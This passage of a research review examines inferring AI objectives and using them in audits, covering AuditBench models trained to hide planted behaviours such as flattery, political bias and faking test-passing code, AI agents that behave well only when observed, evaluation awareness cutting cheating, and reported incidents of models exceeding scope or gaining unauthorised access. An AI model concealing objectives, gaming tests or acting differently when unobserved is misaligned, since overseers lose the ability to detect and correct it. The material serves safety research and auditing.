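These results pass an easy form of the new-situations test. An adviser who has judged that one entity does more good will probably recommend it to a donor, and the $100,000 prompt explicitly asked for more money to go to "more useful" entities. The pairwise advice agreed better with the pairwise preferences than the two preference measures agreed with each other. This comparison is rough because it involves different numbers of entities, but it suggests that changing the format of the question affects the answers at least as much as changing its subject from impact to donations. The results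 still matter in practice because a user who asks for advice may not know that the model consistently favours some entities.

The models' preferences also predicted their refusals. The researchers repeated each donation question until the model gave a usable answer, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models needed more attempts for entities they ranked low. The table gives the rank correlations, where a positive number means the model did more for the entities it preferred.

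| Model | Donation advice | Willingness to advise | Accuracy on reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 |

The correlations for refusals use totals for each entity. For individual pairs, the preference scores explained only 5% to 31% of the variation in the number of attempts. Controversy may also explain part of the pattern. If models tend to rank controversial entities low and avoid advising on them, the ranking would predict refusals without causing them. The reasons three of the models gave for refusing are consistent with this. They appealed to neutrality in 27% to 30% of their refusals for the lowest-ranked quarter of entities, but in only 1% or 2% for the highest-ranked quarter.

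### From preferences to performance

The last column of the table comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user told the model that a correct answer would win $1,000 for a particular entity in a competition. Models B and C answered more accurately for entities they preferred. Model D answered less accurately for entities it preferred, although its correlation met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance only on a second, smaller set of questions. Models A and E showed no significant relationship.

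Even the clearest effect was tiny. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation reaches 0.64 only because each entity's score averages thousands of answers, which removes most of the noise. Knowing the entity barely helps predict whether the model will answer any single question correctly.

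Slama and colleagues also tested agents on 53 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 16 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark. They told each model that success would benefit one of its five most preferred or five least preferred entities. Preference had no significant effect on success in any model, but the researchers acknowledge that they had limited statistical power. Each model completed 2,650 GAIA runs and 800 Cybench runs. At a success rate near 50%, a simple comparison would need a difference of about 4 percentage points on GAIA and 7 on Cybench to reach significance, so an effect as small as the one on BoolQ would be undetectable.

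They suggest two explanations for the weak link with performance. Training models to be helpful may suppress the effect of preferences. If so, the effect could return when a request is ambiguous or the training is weaker. Alternatively, the rankings may reflect associations learned from text and have little to do with goals. The experiments can't distinguish between the two.

### Offering a preferred outcome as a reward

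Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, chose tasks on which a model can visibly try harder. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The utilities covered government policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, country or animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

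Part of that accuracy is easy to achieve. A rule that picks the larger number would also get many of the choices about lives right, because the models almost always preferred saving more members of the same group. But choices between the policies involve no such count, and the utilities still predicted 92.1% of them.

The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For example, a model might write about bike lanes to save 60 giant pandas. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

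The researchers ran three more comparisons to check that prompts could change writing quality and that the judges could detect the change. The table excludes ties.

| First version | Second version | Wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to make the greatest possible effort | Not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
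| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A high-ranked outcome made no reliable difference to the writing for any model on any task. But urging the models to make an effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

The main comparison covered 8,400 pairs of texts, and the judges called 4,535 of them ties. Even if the true win rate were 53.6%, the top of its interval, the high-ranked outcome would win only about three more comparisons than it lost per 100 pairs, including ties. The experiment therefore rules out a large average effect on these tasks, but not one as small as Model C's on BoolQ.

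Urging effort made the essays about 17 words longer and the failure reports about 66 words longer. The judges tended to prefer longer texts, so length may explain some of the apparent benefit. This doesn't weaken the comparison with the promised outcomes, because models trying harder for high-ranked outcomes could have written more too, yet their essays for those outcomes were only 0.3 words longer on average than their essays for low-ranked ones.

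### Did the models have a reason to try harder?

The models may not have believed that anyone would fund the outcome. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiments, gives two replies. First, the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of competition prompt and did change the writing. Second, when the models reasoned before answering, they rarely expressed suspicion and much more often took the offer at face value. The change in the writing shows that the models responded to the description of the prize, but not that they believed it. A model trained to avoid assisting with bioweapons might write a worse essay whenever the prompt mentions them, whoever it thinks will receive the money.

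In the writing tasks, texts written for high-ranked outcomes beat texts written with the ordinary prompt only 48.6% of the time. The effort comparison showed that the ordinary prompt left plenty of room for improvement, so this result can't be explained by the models already doing their best. On standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, even a strong appeal for effort didn't raise scores, so those tests can't show whether a model would work harder for an outcome it prefers.

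Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable trend towards a larger effect in pairs with a larger gap in utility, although one would be expected if the prizes had simply been too small. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps did have the highest win rate, at 57.3%. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, this came entirely from the policies, apparently because the models wrote worse for policies they ranked low, not better for ones they ranked high. Together with the results for harmful outcomes, this suggests that some strongly disliked outcomes may reduce quality even though preferred outcomes don't improve it. Turning on reasoning for the essays did not change the main result.

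The controls don't rule out that a model can have a goal without working harder for it. A professional translator may care deeply about pandas and still translate equally well for every client. A model trained to do good work for everyone might act on its preferences only when it chooses or recommends something. Urging effort and assigning a role are instructions, so they don't show that a promised reward can improve the writing. Without an example of a reward that does, we can't distinguish a model that is indifferent to pandas from one that never works harder for a reward. The experiment also had no human comparison group, so we don't know whether people would write better essays for their preferred causes under the same conditions.

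Zhou and Ackerman conclude that utilities fitted to choices should not count as evidence of desires that motivate a model, and that preferences which look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion fits their results, but the second depends on what the model is doing. Some of the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far more than people from Western Europe. This ranking may not affect an essay about bike lanes, but Slama and colleagues found that models follow their rankings when they advise on donations, and a model that helps allocate aid could do the same.

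### Asking a model how it will behave

A questionnaire is a cheap alternative to fitting an objective, and Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, studied when the answers predict behaviour. They tested 11 models on four tasks:

- a card game that measures risk-taking
- a test of whether the model gives in to social pressure, which they use to measure sycophancy
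- a test of whether its stated confidence is reliable, which they use to measure honesty
- a word-sorting test of implicit bias

One questionnaire asked about the specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. The other measured the *Big Five*, a standard set of broad personality traits such as conscientiousness. The researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of settings, such as system prompt and sampling temperature, and calculated how well its answers tracked its behaviour across them.

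When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks, close to typical results for people. Big Five scores predicted essentially nothing. The researchers then moved the task to a separate conversation, where the model couldn't see its earlier answers.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of the behaviour itself |
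|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour with the questionnaire in its context matched its behaviour without it. For sycophancy, the two were unrelated, although the models answered the questionnaire fairly consistently. The questionnaire evidently acted as a prompt. A model that had just endorsed resisting social pressure was more likely to resist it, but this did little to predict what it would do in a new conversation.

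The negative correlations for implicit bias mean that when a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, it gave more stereotyped answers. The researchers had expected this, based on studies of people. These self-reports can still help predict behaviour, but only if the observer already knows that the relationship is reversed.

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell the most, from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent between conversations, but did not restore the link with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

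These correlations measure whether differences in a model's answers match differences in its behaviour. A model that always behaved the same way and described itself accurately would have no differences to match, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a model's self-description is wrong. The personas partly address this by adding variety, but only in about half of the cases.

An observer who uses self-reports as a baseline should ask about the specific behaviour, in a separate conversation from the one that tests it. Slama and colleagues measured preferences and behaviour in separate conversations, so their donation results can't be due to the model having its own stated preferences in context.

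### The hardest test each study attempted

Few studies have fitted an objective and then tested whether it predicts behaviour after a deliberate change. Yamin and colleagues did so with prompts that supplied new costs or correct probabilities, and Beigi and colleagues came close when they penalised features of a recovered reward. Several other studies went back to the original baseline model and trained it on a recovered reward. This doesn't count here as a deliberate change, because it tests whether the reward can produce similar behaviour rather than whether it predicts what the existing model will do.

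The table covers studies that inferred preferences or rewards from language models' outputs, choices, actions or self-reports. It leaves out experiments that took the goal from the prompt or tested systems other than language models.

| Study | Hardest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | New items | Matched the training reward's label on 72% of test sentences |
| Patel and colleagues | New items | Separated toxic from non-toxic text with an AUC of up to 0.92 |
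| *The Alignment Auditor* | New items | Identified the trained model's reply in 77% of pairs |
| Murthy and colleagues | New items | Half the error of random weights |
| Ajayi and colleagues | New items | 25% to 74% of preference curves never fell as an option improved |
| Freedman and Toni | New items | Predicted 80.4% of choices |
| *The belief-action gap in language model agents* | New items | Predicted 45.2% of moves after reasoning |
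| Mazeika and colleagues | New situations | Largest models named the top-scored option over 60% of the time |
| Khan and colleagues | New situations | Differences between countries vanished when GPT-4o could be neutral |
| *Mind the Gap* | New situations | Models gave neutral answers 48% to 100% of the time when allowed |
| Buchanan and Foster | New situations | Adding an inferior option changed the odds, about fifteenfold in one model |
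| Abels and colleagues | New situations | Usually matched or beat an ideal planner's accuracy in another game |
| Slama and colleagues | Different tasks | Mixed effects on reading questions, none detected on agent tasks |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Different tasks | Preferred outcomes won 51.2% of comparisons |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Different tasks | Self-reports predicted behaviour across conversations in 2 of 11 models |
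| Yamin and colleagues | Deliberate changes | Correlation of 0.56 for new costs, −0.26 for correct probabilities |
| Beigi and colleagues | Deliberate changes | Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2% |

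## Could inferred objectives support an audit?

An inferred objective could help an auditor compare two versions of a model or decide what to test next, but it could not prove that a model has no harmful aims. A model that behaves well whenever someone is recording it leaves the same log as a harmless model, so an objective fitted to that log will look harmless too. The methods also lack a track record. Researchers have built dozens of models with planted flaws for auditors to find, but the main comparison of tools on these models did not include IRL or a fitted utility function.

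### What an auditor needs

An auditor here checks whether a model pursues anything its developer did not intend. The result has to be readable, because a developer can act on "prefers long answers even when a short one is complete" but not on a list of 2,048 weights on a model's activations.

The auditor also needs to know how often the method is wrong about whole models. Suppose five of every 100 models have a hidden objective, and a method flags 90% of those and 10% of the other 95. On average it flags 4.5 models that have a hidden objective and 9.5 that don't, so a flag is right only 32% of the time. The absence of a flag is right more often, because only 0.6% of unflagged models have a hidden objective.

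Nobody can do this calculation for the methods in the earlier sections, because their published error rates are for texts, pairs of replies or single choices. In *The Alignment Auditor*, for example, the inferred reward usually picks out the trained model's reply, but an auditor can't infer from this how often the method would report a harmless objective for a harmful model. To measure this, researchers would have to apply the method to many models, some with a known flaw and some without.

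A method should also warn the auditor when its results are unreliable. *The Alignment Auditor* does this for prompts that lead to unusual replies. A model that conceals an objective would give ordinary replies during the audit, so it would not trigger the warning.

Finally, the auditor needs access, and the methods differ greatly in how much they require.

| Method | What it requires | Who has it |
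|---|---|---|
| Computing a reward from changed probabilities | Token probabilities from the model and its baseline | The developer, or anyone if both models are public |
| Fitting a reward to samples | Thousands of replies from both models | Anyone who can query both |
| Searching a recovered reward for reward hacking | The same samples, plus 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking | Someone who has already noticed the hacking |
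| Fitting a utility to choices | Many answers to menus | Anyone who can query the model |
| Reading a utility from logits | The raw scores for "A" and "B" | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Fitting values to moves and activations | Activations at every step and a full record of each situation | The developer, or anyone who can run a public model |
| Fitting preferences to games | Repeated runs with known payoffs | Anyone who can run the agent |
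| Fitting an objective to logs of real work | Logs with the agent's full context, tools and permissions | The developer, and sometimes the customer |

An outsider can therefore fit a utility to almost any commercial model, but usually needs the developer's agreement to recover a training reward, because the baseline is rarely public.

Agreements of this kind have become broader. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluation group, internal documents, written answers and interviews. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same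 access to its internal tools as its own risk-assessment team in October 2026, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

Readers outside the agreement still see much less. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about how much AI speeds up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

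### Blind tests with planted behaviour

One way to measure an auditing method is to hide a known flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They used a model whose objective was reward hacking and trained it to conceal this. Three of four teams found the objective. Such contests are hard to repeat because they need skilled auditors who don't already know the objective.

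In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models and had an AI agent audit them. They trained each model from a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to show one of 14 behaviours. One behaviour is to flatter the user in every conversation, and another is to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third is to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers.

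The researchers made four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all four not to confess. In each pair, one model was trained only on replies that did not reveal the behaviour, while the other's training also penalised confessions.

The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the behaviour. An audit succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

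| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the start of the model's reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
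| Changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best results depended on the helper model. Without it, the same techniques succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of audits, no better than chat alone. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models, but none matched those three results.

The way researchers trained a model affected audit success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned from documents and had milder training against confessing, compared with 22.2% on models that learned from conversations and had stronger training against it. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which of these models best resembles a future commercial one, so an auditor can't take either figure as the expected success rate.

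Even these figures are generous, because one correct guess in ten counts as a success. The benchmark also can't measure a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. False alarms are a concern because the changes meant to make models more honest often led them to falsely report misalignment, and the agent then wasted time on false leads.

None of the 13 configurations that Sheshadri and colleagues tested used IRL or a fitted utility, but either method could be tried, since the original Llama model and the altered versions are public. A reward fitted to samples from the original and an altered version would probably detect constant flattery. It would probably miss the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, unless some prompts came from users who said they worked there. The auditing agent found that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits when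 the altered model had to write the user's messages, because the users it invented often claimed to work at Anthropic. A utility fitted to policy choices might reveal the loyalty to Russia. It couldn't reveal that a model becomes more excitable as a conversation goes on, because each menu is a separate conversation.

Some evidence supports comparing a model with its baseline. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after narrow training. The agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model. They warn that narrow training may leave clearer traces than ordinary training.

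Finding the evidence may not be enough to identify a behaviour. In the model that fakes programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of competition problems. These features were close to the answer, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. An auditor who found a large weight on such a feature in a recovered reward would have the same difficulty connecting it to the behaviour.

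### Logs that a harmless objective also explains

A planted flaw shows up sooner or later if the auditor finds the right prompt. The harder case is a system that behaves well whenever someone records it. Suppose an auditor is considering two explanations of an agent's log. On the harmless explanation, the agent follows its instructions everywhere. On the concealed explanation, it follows them when it detects an observer and otherwise sometimes pursues a harmful objective. Bayes' rule gives

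odds after the log = odds before the log × P(log if harmless) / P(log if concealed)

Suppose the auditor starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the harmless explanation over the concealed one, and the log contains 1,000 tasks without any misconduct. If the agent always detects the observer, the log has a probability of 1 under both explanations. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds would stay at 99 to 1 even after another million clean tasks.

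The result is different if the agent sometimes fails to detect the observer. The table assumes that it then misbehaves in 5% of tasks.

| Tasks in which the agent detects the observer | Probability of 1,000 clean tasks if concealed | Odds after the log |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7% | About 15,000 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 104 to 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 99 to 1 |

A long log with no misbehaviour is therefore strong evidence that an agent isn't misbehaving with little regard for observers, but it barely lowers the probability that the agent detects observers nearly every time and misbehaves only when it finds none.

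Fitting an objective to the log does not solve this problem, because the harmless and concealed objectives differ only in situations the log does not include. Bayesian IRL would keep both if its prior included both. But if the reward function cannot represent whether the system is being observed, the method excludes the concealed objective from the start, and more data only increases the probability it assigns to the harmless one.

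An agent can fit this pattern without planning to deceive anyone, because training may have made it more careful in situations that look like tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment, which they call very tentative, that gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

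Under the softmax rule, the sentence lowered Fable 5.2's log-odds of cheating by 1.9 and Fable 5.1's by less than 0.2. An auditor who saw only the labelled runs would infer a much stronger aversion to cheating than Fable 5.2 showed in the unlabelled runs. However, Fable 5.2 may have read the sentence as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, in which case it was following an apparent instruction and not hiding anything.

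Anthropic looks for this kind of awareness in its own audits. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached a threshold score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an auditor can't tell how far to discount an objective inferred from those transcripts.

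The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated caused the improvement. Inferring an objective from the models' behaviour in the tests would not settle the dispute, since both explanations predict that this behaviour would improve.

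### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

An auditor can vary the test conditions, as peralice did, and include the condition in the fit. If a model acts the same way whether or not it has signs of a test, that is some evidence that it isn't concealing its objective. The strength of this evidence depends on how different the conditions seem to the model, because a model that recognises every version as a test will also act the same way in all of them.

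Logs from real use have the advantage of recording real work instead of tests. Suppose an agent with a concealed objective would misbehave in one real task in 1,000. A log of 1,000 clean tasks would multiply the odds of the harmless explanation by only 2.7, but 10,000 clean tasks would multiply them by about 22,000. This assumes that the auditor would recognise the misconduct in the log and that the agent doesn't treat real work as observed.

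Searching logs at this scale is difficult even for a developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes looking for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a fourth because it left out some other transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The transcripts included evaluations and training runs, so the results don't show how the models behave for customers. Anthropic was also looking for one specific kind of event, which is much easier than fitting an objective to everything the agents did.

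If a model's activations show that it has detected a test and that this changed its choice, an auditor knows not to treat the choice as typical. If they show no sign of this, the tool may have missed it. *AuditBench* gives reason for caution, since tools that read or changed activations did worse on average than ordinary chat on the models trained more strongly not to confess.

### What a risk report rests on today

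Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is unlikely. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment should cause little harm, and that severe misalignment that is both unknown and present across contexts is very unlikely. For the last claim, it cites experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to be adversarial, the current models' training, and the company's alignment assessment. It also relies on monitoring and other safeguards to limit the harm if some of these claims are wrong.

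An inferred objective would mainly inform the alignment assessment, which has the weakness described above. Anthropic lists among the assessment's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than it expects.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. But they judged the report "far from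 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR (2026) had already raised this doubt about detection in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was, since evaluation awareness may weaken the assessment. If limited capabilities are the main reason for confidence, that reason will weaken as models improve, and evidence about objectives will matter more. An objective inferred from the assessment's own tests would not be independent evidence, because a model that recognised the tests would distort both the assessment and the inference.

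Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, identifies two broader problems: there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or refute. Inferred objectives could help a little with the second problem. A fitted utility is an explicit formula, so a developer could publish it with its predictions for new menus, and an outsider could check those predictions by querying the model.

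### Comparing versions and choosing tests

Comparing versions of a model is probably the most practical use of inferred objectives today. An auditor can give the old and new versions the same sets of options and look for changes in the weights fitted to their choices. Suppose the old version of a medical model diagnosed illness whenever its stated probability was at least 0.2, and the new version does so only at 0.4 or above. The new version's decisions imply that it puts less weight on avoiding missed illnesses relative to avoiding false alarms, and the developer should find out why. Distortions from the wording or order of the options will partly cancel if they affect both versions equally.

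An outsider can also use the guessing game on two public versions of a commercial model instead of a model and its private baseline. The fitted "reward" would summarise what changed between the versions, though it would not be the reward used in training. As with the cybersecurity tests, an apparent improvement might arise because the newer version more often detects that it is being tested, so the auditor would still need to vary the test conditions.

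The other use of inferred objectives is to choose the next test. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis about a model is much easier than coming up with the right one. When several objectives fit a log, the auditor can look for a situation in which they predict different actions. For example, if a coding agent's log fits both "fix the bug" and "make the tests pass", the auditor can give it a bug that the tests don't cover. The agent's behaviour is then evidence even if the fitted objectives were inaccurate. Rewards too inaccurate to serve as findings, such as those from Patel and colleagues' label-free method, could therefore still suggest tests.

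Neither use would let an auditor certify a model. If a fit suggests an unwanted preference and new tests confirm it, the developer has a specific fault to correct. If the fit shows no unwanted preference, the auditor has learned little about objectives that the model shows only when it detects no observer, or about how it behaves with untested prompts, tools and scaffolds.
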